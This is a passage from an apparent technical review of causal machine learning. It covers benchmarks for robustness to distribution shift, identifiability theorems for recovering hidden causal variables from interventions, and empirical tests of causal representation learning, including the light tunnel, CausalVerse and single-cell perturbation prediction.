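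The pattern is limited evidence because models differ in many ways at once. A larger network may recognise both shapes and backgrounds better, which would produce a rising line even if every network would do better in the test domain if it ignored the backgrounds. Nastl and Hardt's comparison avoids this problem by changing the features directly. On their data, removing the non-causal features did not help.

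Average accuracy over a test set can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution have lower accuracy. The method found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set.

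For example, suppose an older model is right on 70% of the images both in a subset that makes up 55% of the test set and in the rest. A newer model, which is also better on the training distribution, is right on 66% of the subset and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 77%, so it looks like a clear improvement, although it is less accurate on the subset, which contains most of the images.

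A search like this tends to find unfavourable examples, and with enough examples some would fit the pattern by chance. But the examples in each subset it found had recognisable content in common, which chance alone would not explain. The result matters most when a subset corresponds to a group people care about, such as patients with a particular condition. It does not show that a causal method would do better on these subsets.

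The argument about misspecified benchmarks can also become circular. If researchers count a benchmark as a proper test only when ordinary training does badly on it, ordinary training will do badly on every proper test by definition. The audit supports the conclusion that existing benchmarks cannot show whether causal methods protect against harmful spurious correlations. It also suggests that shifts of this kind are uncommon in the data sets collected so far, but does not settle how common they are in practice. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who favour causal methods, and ask them for real data sets on which the methods succeed.

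### Telling the explanations apart

Some of the necessary tests would need no new data. The benchmarks include labels for their test domains, so researchers could train one model on the causal features in the training domains and another on the same features in the test domain, and compare them there. If their predicted probabilities are equally good, the causal features were close to invariant, and models using only those features did worse than ordinary training because the other features were informative and did not shift enough to do harm.

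If the model trained in the test domain is clearly better, and a shortage of training data doesn't explain the difference, the relation between the causal features and the target has changed. Measuring more variables could show why. For food stamps, Reddy and colleagues suggest that differences in state policy act as a hidden confounder. Researchers could add each state's eligibility rules to the data and check whether the difference between the two models disappears. If it does, the rules were a missing cause, and also a confounder if they influenced household income or other features.

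If the difference remains no matter what researchers measure, the mechanism itself may vary from place to place. This would not surprise social scientists. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes appear to have improved teaching results in Tennessee, but much less in California.

Testing the claim about misspecified benchmarks requires new data sets, which researchers should choose before seeing how any model performs. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change some parts of a system but not others. Researchers could state in advance which correlations the event should break, and for which groups of people. If models with all features still did better, including in those groups, the claim would be much weaker.

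Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases of this type. In one, models trained on raw data from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after a hospital changed its records system in 2008. Models stayed accurate when researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. This supports using stable concepts as features, but not specifically using causes of the target.

In the other case, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients because hospitals sent them to intensive care. The researchers wanted to use predicted risk to decide whom to treat at home, where patients would not get that care. Restricting the model to causes of death would not have solved the problem, since asthma affects the risk of death through both the illness and the treatment it leads to. The model would also have needed to represent the hospitals' treatment policy,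 which sending patients home would change.

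## When causal variables can be recovered from raw data

A model trained with an invariance penalty on photographs or other data without named features learns a representation that helps predict a particular target. Causal representation learning has the more ambitious goal of recovering the unobserved causal variables themselves and the graph that connects them.

In the standard formulation, hidden variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) follow a structural causal model. An unknown mixing function g turns them into observations, X = g(Z), and the learner sees only X. For example, Z₁ could be how far a tap is open, Z₂ the water level in the basin below it, and X a photograph of both. The theorems in this section all assume that g is the same in every environment. Nearly all also assume that g is invertible, which in this example means that the photograph determines both variables. The learner has to find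 the causal graph and an encoder, a function that computes Z from X.

### Why one data set is not enough

Suppose that a ball's horizontal position Z₁ and vertical position Z₂ are independent, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) / 2π,

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables,

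Z₁′ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 and Z₂′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2,

and these are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A mixing function that first turns the axes back and then applies g produces exactly the same pictures from Z₁′ and Z₂′ as g does from Z₁ and Z₂. No amount of data can tell the two descriptions apart, and the same is true for every other angle.

If g is linear, this problem disappears when the hidden variables are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. If g can be nonlinear, the problem returns for every continuous distribution. With two independent variables, for example, one can transform each to be Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then reverse the transformations. The new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of both old variables. The rotation angle can also vary with the distance from the origin, which gives infinitely many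 nonlinear alternatives.

Causal relations add another ambiguity. Let Z₁ := N₁ and Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂, where the noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The noise terms determine the tap and the water level, so the photograph is also a function of N₁ and N₂. A model with two independent variables and no arrows therefore fits the photographs as well as the true model does.

### What counts as recovery

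Some ambiguity remains even with ideal data, because the hidden variables have no natural order or units. The usual goal is to recover them up to relabelling and rescaling. As *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines it, each learned variable must satisfy

Ẑ_j = ψ_j(Z_π(j)),

where π reorders the variables and ψ_j is an invertible function of one variable, such as a change of units or a logarithm. The learned graph must also match the true one after the same reordering. A weaker goal is to recover blocks, where a group of learned numbers describes a group of true variables without separating them.

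*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that interventions cannot determine the true variables' labels or scales. For every intervention on the true variables, an intervention on the same number of relabelled and rescaled variables produces the same observations. If the variables are a tap's setting and the water level, a recovered model therefore can't predict how many centimetres the water will rise. It can still be used to measure how strongly the tap affects the level, if the measure doesn't depend on units. One such measure is how much the joint distribution changes when the arrow from tap to level is cut and the level responds instead to an independent draw from the distribution of tap settings.

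### One intervention per variable

Data from interventions can supply the missing information. A perfect intervention, such as filling the basin by hand to a random level, cuts a variable off from its causal parents and gives it a new distribution. A soft intervention, such as partly blocking the drain, changes the variable's mechanism but may leave its parents with some influence.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied the case where both the causal model and the mixing are linear. They assumed one environment without interventions and, for each hidden variable, an environment with a perfect intervention on that variable alone. The learner does not know which variable each intervention targets. They proved that these data identify the graph, the hidden variables and the mixing.

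The proof compares the inverse covariance matrices of the environments. For the tap and the basin, the inverse covariance matrix of Z corresponds to the expression

z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²,

with one square for each mechanism. An intervention that gives Z₁ a variance of 4 replaces z₁² with z₁²/4. The difference, −0.75·z₁², involves a single direction, so the difference between the two matrices has rank one. A perfect intervention that gives Z₂ a variance of 4 replaces (z₂ − z₁)² with z₂²/4. The difference now involves two directions and has rank two.

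Linear mixing changes how these directions appear in the observations but not their number. A difference of rank one therefore means that the intervened variable has no parents, and the direction of that difference shows how to compute the variable from X. The learner removes this direction from the other differences, looks for a difference that now has rank one, and repeats the process until it has found every variable.

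If even one variable lacks an intervention, recovery can fail. Suppose nobody intervenes on the water level, Z₂. Then Z₂ − Z₁, the part of the level that the tap, Z₁, doesn't explain, fits the data as well as Z₂ does, but it has no arrow from the tap. Filling the basin by hand would rule out this alternative, because the level would no longer follow the tap and Z₂ − Z₁ would depend on Z₁.

Soft interventions on every variable are not enough to recover them either. If Z₁ causes Z₂, then for almost any number c, Z₂ + c·Z₁ is also an effect of Z₁, and its mechanism changes in the same environments as Z₂'s, so it could be mistaken for Z₂. In the linear case, soft interventions reveal which variables are upstream of which, but not every direct arrow. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja et al., 2023) proves a related result for polynomial mixing. With imperfect interventions,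 each learned variable may still be a mixture of a few true ones, but the theorem needs no assumptions about how the hidden variables are distributed or depend on one another.

### How a difference between data sets reveals a variable

Von Kügelgen and colleagues removed the restriction to linear models. For any number of hidden variables, they assume at least one pair of environments per variable. In each pair, two perfect interventions on the same variable give it different distributions. The learner knows which environments form a pair, but not which variable they target. It does not need data without interventions.

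The main argument has four steps:

1. The density of X in an environment equals the density of Z multiplied by a factor that describes how g stretches space. This factor is the same in both environments of a pair because g is the same.
2. The density of Z is the product of the mechanisms. The two environments share every mechanism except that of the intervened variable Z_i.
3. Dividing one density of X by the other cancels everything they share. What remains is the new density of Z_i in the first environment divided by its new density in the second.
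4. This ratio depends on the photograph only through the value of Z_i. If it always rises or always falls with Z_i, it is an invertible function of Z_i, so the learner has recovered Z_i up to rescaling.

For example, suppose that someone fills the basin by hand to levels that are Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 1 in one data set and mean 0 in the other. The logarithm of the density ratio is then z₂ − 0.5. A classifier trained to tell which data set a photograph came from estimates this quantity as its log-odds, provided the data sets are equally large. If an ideal classifier gives a photograph log-odds of 0.7, the water level is 1.2, even though no photograph was labelled with its level.

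Once the learner has all the variables, it can recover the graph. A perfect intervention on Z_i removes the influence of its causes, so any variable still associated with Z_i is one of its direct or indirect effects. Conditional independence tests then separate the direct effects from the indirect ones, if faithfulness holds. The theorem also requires a smooth g, a known number of hidden variables, and smooth densities that are positive everywhere.

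The argument is harder with only one intervention per variable, because the learner has to compare data from the intervention with ordinary data. This comparison works for the tap, which has no parents. For the water level, let p̃₂ be the density of Z₂ under the intervention. The ratio is then p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁), which depends on both variables.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues nevertheless proved that one perfect intervention on each variable is enough when there are only two variables and the learner also has ordinary data. Once the learner has found the tap, it can rule out mixtures of the tap and the level, because filling the basin by hand makes the level independent of the tap. Solutions that confuse which environment changed which variable are harder to rule out. To exclude them, the proof assumes that the old and new mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another, in the spirit of the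 principle of independent mechanisms.

Both theorems allow unknown targets, but the version for many variables requires the learner to know which pairs of environments share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that if each environment changes one variable, knowing these pairs is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. Since the labels are arbitrary anyway, the learner effectively knows the targets.

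### Recovery from score functions

Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, removed the need to know the pairs. They also require two different perfect interventions per variable, but they add ordinary data. Their method uses the score function, the gradient of the logarithm of the density, which has one coordinate for each variable. For the tap and the basin with Gaussian noise, the scores are:

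| Environment | First coordinate (tap) | Second coordinate (level) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | z₂ − 2z₁ | z₁ − z₂ |
| Intervention gives Z₁ variance 4 | z₂ − 1.25z₁ | z₁ − z₂ |
| Perfect intervention gives Z₂ variance 4 | −z₁ | −z₂/4 |
| Perfect intervention gives Z₂ variance 9 | −z₁ | −z₂/9 |

The intervention on the tap changes only the first coordinate of the ordinary score. An intervention on the level changes both, because the tap is a parent of the level. The scores under the two interventions on the level differ only in the second coordinate. In general, an intervention changes the ordinary score in the coordinates of its target and the target's parents, while the scores under two perfect interventions on the same variable differ only in that variable's coordinate.

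The algorithm has access only to X, so it starts with the differences between the scores of X in different environments. For any candidate encoder, it can multiply these by a matrix of derivatives to get the score differences for the learned variables. An encoder that mixes variables generally spreads the differences over more coordinates, so the algorithm looks for the encoder with the fewest changed coordinates. It then identifies each variable's parents from the coordinates that change under an intervention on that variable.

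If the pairs are unknown, the algorithm tries every way of matching the environments, and only a correct matching can satisfy all the constraints. The theorem does not require faithfulness. However, the search can take a lot of computation, since there are 120 possible matchings for five variables and more than 3.6 million for ten. Estimating the scores accurately is also a serious practical problem. In simulations with five hidden variables and known pairs, the algorithm recovered nearly every arrow from exact scores, but with estimated scores it made about five errors per graph, in graphs that had only about five arrows on average.

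### Changing several variables at once

The theorems above require each intervention to change a single mechanism, which is an extreme version of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Real interventions are often less precise. For example, an attempt to alter one gene may also affect others.

*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when the mixing is linear, hidden causal variables can be recovered from interventions on unknown combinations of them. The proof requires at least as many environments as hidden variables, with target sets that are linearly independent when written as columns of zeros and ones. It also assumes that a given variable gets the same new mechanism every time it is intervened on.

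Suppose one environment changes variables 1 and 2, a second changes 1 and 3, and a third changes 2 and 3. Adding the first two score differences and subtracting the third leaves twice the effect of changing variable 1 alone. The targets are unknown, so the algorithm has to search for such combinations. Perfect interventions then identify everything up to relabelling and rescaling if the causal model has additive noise. Soft interventions again leave each variable mixed with its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes).

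*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduced the number of environments needed much further for linear models with linear mixing. Each environment sets several unknown variables to a constant. For every two variables, some environment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Six well-chosen environments are enough for 20 variables, and ten are enough for 252. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, and no method could improve on this rate even if it observed all the variables and knew the targets. The result also requires ordinary data at two noise levels, with each variable's noise variance changing by a different factor between them.

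Most theorems in this field assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also prove error bounds for finite samples. The only earlier bounds they know of cover linear mixing with interventions on one variable at a time. In that setting, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### Many environments without perfect interventions

Many mechanisms may differ at once between hospitals or years, even when no one has intervened to cut a variable off from its causes. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied how much can be learned from such environments when both the mechanisms and the mixing are nonlinear and unknown. Their main condition is that the environments differ in enough independent ways, as measured by the first and second derivatives of the log-density of the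 causal variables Z.

The second derivatives of the log-density show which variables are directly linked. Two variables are independent given all the others exactly when the mixed second derivative with respect to both is zero everywhere. Choosing the solution with the fewest links recovers the moral graph, which joins each variable to its parents, its children and its children's other parents, but doesn't show the direction of the links. Each learned variable may still be a mixture of a true variable and some of its neighbours. For example, if Z₁ and Z₃ both cause Z₂, all three are neighbours in the moral graph, and each learned variable may be a mixture of all three.

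Ng and colleagues also recover the directions, by assuming Gaussian noise and nonlinear mechanisms. If Z_i has no effects and its noise is additive, z_i appears in only one term of the log-density, −(z_i − f(parents))²/2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The second derivative with respect to z_i is then −1/σ² everywhere, so any third derivative that involves z_i at least twice is zero. The learner uses this to find a variable with no effects, fixes its place in the graph, and repeats the search among the others. The environments must vary enough for these third derivatives to distinguish variables with no effects from those with effects.

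In this result, a learned variable can still be mixed with a parent, but only if that parent also directly causes every effect of the variable. For example, if Z₁ causes Z₂, the learned variable might be Z₂ + c·Z₁ instead of Z₂. If Z₂ also causes Z₃ but Z₁ doesn't do so directly, computing Z₃ from this mixture requires Z₁ as well. This adds an arrow from Z₁ to Z₃, which the learner can detect. If Z₁ already has an arrow to every effect of Z₂, the mixture adds no arrow.

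The theorems differ greatly in how many environments they need. For a chain of ten hidden variables, Z₁ → Z₂ → … → Z₁₀, their conditions give these numbers:

| Result | Mixing | Changes between environments | Environments | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Several variables set to constants | As few as 6, with two noise levels | Everything |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | 11 | Everything |
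| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear | Two perfect interventions per variable, known pairs | 20 | Everything |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Nonlinear | Two perfect interventions per variable, unknown pairs | 21 | Everything |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nonlinear | Sufficiently varied, of any kind | 30 | Links without directions; eight variables unmixed |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear | Sufficiently varied, of any kind | 56 | All arrows; nine variables unmixed |

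"Everything" here means up to relabelling and rescaling. The two linear results also require linear mechanisms. Theorems that assume less knowledge of the changes generally need more environments. With ten hidden variables, any of these theorems would need far more environments than the four picture styles in the image collection PACS.

### Before-and-after pairs and time order

Paired observations contain much more information than paired data sets. Suppose someone photographs the room, changes the water level by hand, and photographs the room again before anything else can change. The two photographs share all the other noise terms, so only the intervened variable and its effects differ. In the tap example, changing the level does not affect the tap, while changing the tap usually changes the level too. A good encoder must reproduce this pattern in every pair.

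According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), earlier work proved that before-and-after pairs can identify the hidden variables and their graph even if the interventions are random and their targets unknown. The proof still requires perfect interventions on one variable at a time. Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that their pairs of environments are different, because no photograph in one data set corresponds to a particular photograph in the other. Before-and-after pairs are harder to obtain. In biology, for example, measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure it again after an intervention.

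Recordings over time also provide information, because causes come before their effects and so arrows between time steps must point forward. The existing theorems still require more, such as a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step, or a yes-or-no signal for whether an interaction occurred.

*TRACE* (2026) recovers causal variables using data from several domains with different dynamics. It assumes that an invertible function produces each observation from the current hidden variables, and that the distribution of these variables given the previous step varies enough between domains. Under these assumptions, a representation that satisfies the required conditional independences recovers each variable up to relabelling and an increasing or decreasing function. The paper replaces an abstract condition on variability with the concrete requirement that certain differences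 between the domains' transition matrices be linearly independent. This is easier to check in a simulation or a fitted model, but the true matrices can't be read directly from raw observations because they describe hidden variables.

Assumptions about how the hidden variables generate the data can also replace some information about interventions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) assumes that the hidden variables take discrete values and that each observed variable depends on only some of them. The second assumption may be reasonable for a questionnaire, where a question can measure just one or two traits, but it is harder to defend for pixels, since almost any pixel can change when an object moves.

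### Which assumptions data can test

More can be checked in the linear case than in the others. Without measurement noise, the rank of the covariance matrix of X gives the number of hidden variables. Squires and colleagues also showed that under perfect interventions on single variables, the inverse covariance matrices of two environments differ by a matrix of rank one if the environments share a target and, barring coincidences, only if they do. The ordinary environment can also be identified, because its differences from all the others have the lowest total rank.

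The assumption that each intervention targets a single hidden variable is only partly testable. It implies that each intervention changes the ordinary inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank at most two. In simulations with 2,500 examples per environment, a simple test of this implication detected violations much better than chance. But passing the test doesn't prove the assumption. If the hidden variables have no causal connections and every intervention changes two of them, the rank is still two.

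For nonlinear mixing, the density ratio must rise or fall everywhere with the intervened variable. A learner can check this by looking for photographs near which the ratio stays constant. But the ratio is difficult to estimate accurately for high-dimensional data, and the check works only if both interventions targeted the same single variable.

Assumptions about the mixing function are the easiest to test directly, according to *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), which uses a laboratory device whose true settings are known. A method's failure on the device is informative, but success would not guarantee that it works on other systems.

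It is harder to test whether a real action is a perfect intervention on one of the learned variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example with two observed quantities, A and B, whose joint distribution fits both A → B and B → A. Someone who believes that A causes B predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. If A changes, they can reply that the action must also have intervened on A. If only actions that leave A unchanged count as interventions on B, no experiment can refute the model.

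If an action counts as an intervention only when its effects match a causal model's predictions, those effects cannot show that the model is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from several requirements that each seem reasonable, and they examine non-circular alternatives. To make a model testable, researchers have to specify which actions count as which interventions without relying on the model's predictions. This is easier for a water level that anyone can measure than for a variable that a network has extracted from photographs. If its assumptions hold, an identifiability theorem guarantees that only one representation fits, but it does not guarantee that a real action will change one learned variable and leave the mechanisms of the others unchanged.

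## Experiments on learned causal representations

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. To measure how well real algorithms recover the true causal variables, researchers need data for which those variables are known. Most generate such data themselves, following their own method's assumptions. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) tests its theorems on synthetic data built to satisfy their assumptions. Tests that don't favour any one method are rarer, and algorithms perform much worse on them.

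### The light tunnel

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, by Gamella, Bing and Runge, uses the light tunnel, the tabletop optical device from earlier sections. The true causal variables are the tunnel's five inputs: the brightness of its red, green and blue lamps, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of two polarising filters. A camera photographs the light that passes through both filters. The intensity of this light is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant. Other sensors measure the light along the tunnel, the lamps' electric current and the filter angles.

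Different inputs always produce different images. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images explained 97.6% of the variance in the inputs of new images (R² = 0.976). The images therefore contain the information that the algorithms have to find.

The researchers chose one algorithm from each of three families, partly based on whether they could get working code. A computer sets the inputs, so the researchers could sample them from causal models that match each algorithm's assumptions. Only the physical process that turns inputs into images could then violate those assumptions. They also repeated each test with a noise-free simulator, in which a small neural network generates the images.

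The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, compares ordinary data with data from one intervention on each variable. It received 60,000 images. Its main score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between paired learned and true variables, using the pairing that gives the highest average. Another measure was the number of errors in the learned graph, with a reversed arrow counting as two.

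CITRIS, the second algorithm, learns from a sequence of images and a record of which variable someone intervened on at each step. It assigns a group of learned numbers to each true variable. Each group should predict its own variable perfectly and the others not at all.

| Algorithm | Score | Real images | Simulated images | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
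| CITRIS | Average R² for the group's own variable | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for another variable | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0 |

The third algorithm, multiview learning, looks for the causes that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the three lamp colours fairly well from the images and the current and light sensors. It should also have recovered one filter's angle from the images and a sensor that reads that angle almost directly, but the R² was usually only about 0.4. The network that processed the images had not learned the angle, although the one that processed the angle readings had. The image network reached an R² of 0.993 when trained on labelled angles, so it was capable of the task.

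### Wrong assumptions and unreliable training

The contrastive algorithm works on simulated images and fails on real ones, which suggests that its assumptions about the mixing function do not hold for the real device. It assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image. In the real tunnel, the lamps flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise whose relative strength depends on the filter angles. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is highly sensitive to this noise. The evidence is good but not decisive. The simulator also blurs the reflections from the filter frames, which help reveal the individual angles, so this difference could also explain the failure. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show whether noise alone makes the algorithm fail.

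Noise cannot explain the other two failures, since multiview learning and CITRIS did about as badly on the simulated images. The researchers had first tested the algorithms on synthetic data with the original papers' settings, and the original developers helped them with two of the algorithms. They then searched over many settings without finding a good one. Good results on the original test data did not carry over to another simple data set. The cause may be the optimisation, the network architecture, the amount of data or some remaining violation of the assumptions.

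The results also depended heavily on small choices. The contrastive algorithm failed when the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean, and five runs of it on the same real images produced very different graphs. The original CITRIS experiments used the true causal variables to choose among trained models, which would be impossible in a real application.

### CausalVerse

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more varied test built from computer simulations. It has 24 scenes of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. The number of causal variables ranges from three to more than a hundred. Researchers can change the simulations to satisfy or violate a particular assumption.

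The main comparison on images used three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it enters another material. The average scores were:

| Method | What it relies on | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient Change | Varied distributions across domains | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | Comparisons between images | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | What different views share | 0.40 | 0.84 |
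| Mechanism Sparsity | Few links between variables | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Supervised network | The true variables as labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Three of the four methods kept most of the information about the true variables, and so had a high R², but none separated the variables well. One reason is that Contrastive Learning and Multiview aim only to recover blocks of variables. Another is that the scenes violated some of the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change, for example, needs at least 2n + 1 domains if n variables change between them, and these scenes had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a version of the spring scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved.

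Wrong information about the domains was worse than too little. On the pictures of people in rooms, Sufficient Change did slightly worse with one room than with four. With incorrect room labels, its R² fell to −6.8, so its squared error was nearly eight times that of always predicting the average.

Videos were even harder. On a scene of falling objects and a scene with a robot, five methods designed for temporal data had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25 and R² between 0.49 and 0.65.

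### What the recovery scores measure

A high R² does not show that a method has separated the variables, because any invertible linear mixture of them also has an R² of 1. MCC is meant to detect such mixtures, but it can fail when the true variables are correlated, as causally related variables usually are.

Suppose a network learns Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ + 2Z₂, where Z₁ is a tap's setting and Z₂ is the water level, both scaled to have variance 1. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.80 if Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9, although the network mixes them in the same way. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the MCC of a mixed representation can approach 1 as the correlation between the true variables grows. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) also warns that causal dependence makes both scores misleading.

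The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can be high even for noise, because it is calculated from the best pairing of learned and true variables. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as examples. The researchers recommend using many more examples than learned variables and reporting the score of a random representation for comparison.

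These two problems inflate scores, so they cast more doubt on reported successes than on the failures in the light tunnel and CausalVerse.

### Why recovery and prediction are different goals

A causal representation does not by itself make later predictors robust, because recovering the variables does not determine which of them a predictor should use. Even if a network extracted both variables of the two-feature example perfectly from scanned medical records, ordinary regression would still rely on the laboratory reading and do badly at a hospital whose instrument is very inaccurate. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe the contrary view, that robustness comes "for free" with a causal representation, as a common premise of the field.

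A representation can support good prediction without recovering the true causal variables. If it keeps all the information in the data, the best predictor based on it is as good as the best predictor based on the true variables, even if the representation mixes them together. Separating the variables can still help. A predictor may need fewer examples to learn from them, and someone who knows which variable has shifted can leave it out. Someone who also knows the causal graph may be able to predict the effects of untried interventions.

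Tests of recovery therefore need known causal variables, a score that detects mixing, and a separate score for the graph. Tests of prediction can be run without knowing the true variables, but they need environments or interventions left out of training, simple baselines, and an equally well-tuned model without the causal part.

### Predicting what happens to cells

Cell biology is a natural application because experimenters can intervene on individual genes and measure thousands of others. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) trains a model called PerturbedVAE on cells with one altered gene and tests it on 112 pairs of altered genes that never appeared together in its training data.

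PerturbedVAE divides a cell's hidden state into a background part and a part that responds to the intervention. Training pushes the background part to be the same in altered and unaltered cells, so that the other part captures the intervention's effects. The responsive variables form a causal graph with linear mechanisms that depend on which genes the experimenter altered. The researchers predict the effect of altering a pair of genes by giving the model both genes' labels at once.

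PerturbedVAE had a root mean squared error of 0.447 on the unseen pairs, compared with 0.489 for the best of three simple learning methods and between 0.498 and 0.613 for four large pretrained models. It also did better than four earlier models with hidden causal variables.

However, an even simpler baseline, which adds up the changes that each gene causes on its own, was slightly better. Its error over the whole genome was 0.442, against 0.449 for PerturbedVAE. Jiang and colleagues point out that the baseline's R² was negative while PerturbedVAE's was 0.98. On the same targets, a lower squared error implies a higher R², so the two scores must average over cells or genes in different ways. R² also does little to distinguish the learned models, since all of those in the main comparison scored about 0.95 or more.

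Removing the step that aligns the background parts made predictions for unseen pairs worse. However, the main experiments do not include a model with this step and no causal graph, so the result does not show that the graph improves prediction. The learned graph contained several known biological relations, such as an influence of the gene TP73 on CDKN1A, which helps stop cell division, but the researchers do not regard this as a comprehensive validation.

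Simple baselines are hard to beat across this field. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five large pretrained models and two other deep networks with such baselines, and none did better. *Systema* found that simple averages over altered cells performed about as well as three established methods on ten data sets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers it still open whether large models beat simple baselines, because some do better on other measures, and recommends choosing the measure to suit the application.

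A second model represents how the hidden variables change over time. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2026) reports better predictions for unseen interventions than earlier methods. Its theorem on recovering the hidden variables assumes that the learned model matches the distribution of a cell's measurements given that cell's earlier measurements. But the data come from different cells at each time, and such snapshots do not generally determine that distribution. The better predictions are therefore not evidence that the model has found the true causal variables.

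The clearest gain from separating variables came from a method that used no causal graph. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) started with OpenPhenom, a large network pretrained on microscope images of cells. They rescaled its representation to remove correlations, then applied independent component analysis, which rotates the axes to make the variables as independent as possible. They tested how well each version distinguished altered cells from unaltered ones on laboratory plates left out of training. For the gene MTOR, the chance of ranking an altered sample above an unaltered one was 66.3% with the original representation, 69.0% after rescaling and 70.5% after the rotation. With a random rotation instead, it was 67.9%.

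The pattern was similar for the other five genes, with most of the improvement coming from the rescaling. A rotation adds no information, but the classifier was a set of decision trees, which split on one variable at a time. The trees could more easily ignore differences between plates once those differences were concentrated in a few variables. This supports separating variables for prediction, but it does not show that the variables are the true biological causes, which are unknown for these images.

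### Predicting in new environments from images

Some methods learn a representation of an action instead of the whole scene. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) compares pictures taken before and after an action, and trains a network to represent the change in the same way whatever the object. It reports the best out-of-distribution results so far on Causal Triplet, a test of recognising actions in new situations.

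Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, address a different problem. The right invariance depends on the causal structure, which users may not know. Their method, SaCRL, does not try to recover the hidden variables or a full graph. It considers three conditions on a representation:

1. The representation is independent of the environment given the label, as in anticausal prediction.
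2. The label is independent of the environment given the representation, the condition behind IRM.
3. The representation is independent of the environment.

SaCRL measures how far the representation violates each condition, giving violations V₁, V₂ and V₃. It then adds to the training loss a multiple of

−(1/β) · log(e^(−βV₁) + e^(−βV₂) + e^(−βV₃)).

When β is large, this is close to the smallest violation, so training mostly enforces the condition that is easiest to satisfy. The theory assumes representations that predict well can satisfy only the correct condition.

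SaCRL chose the correct structure at least 95% of the time in simulations with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data simulated from published causal graphs. Its predictions were less convincing. When the colours reversed on Colored MNIST, its accuracy was 45.2%, above ERM's 27.2% and IRM's 21.3% but below the 50% expected from guessing. SaCRL chose the first condition in 92% of runs. CIRCE, which always enforces this condition, had only 10.3% accuracy, so choosing the right condition cannot by itself explain SaCRL's advantage.

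SaCRL also had the highest average accuracy on three collections of ordinary images:

| Data set | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

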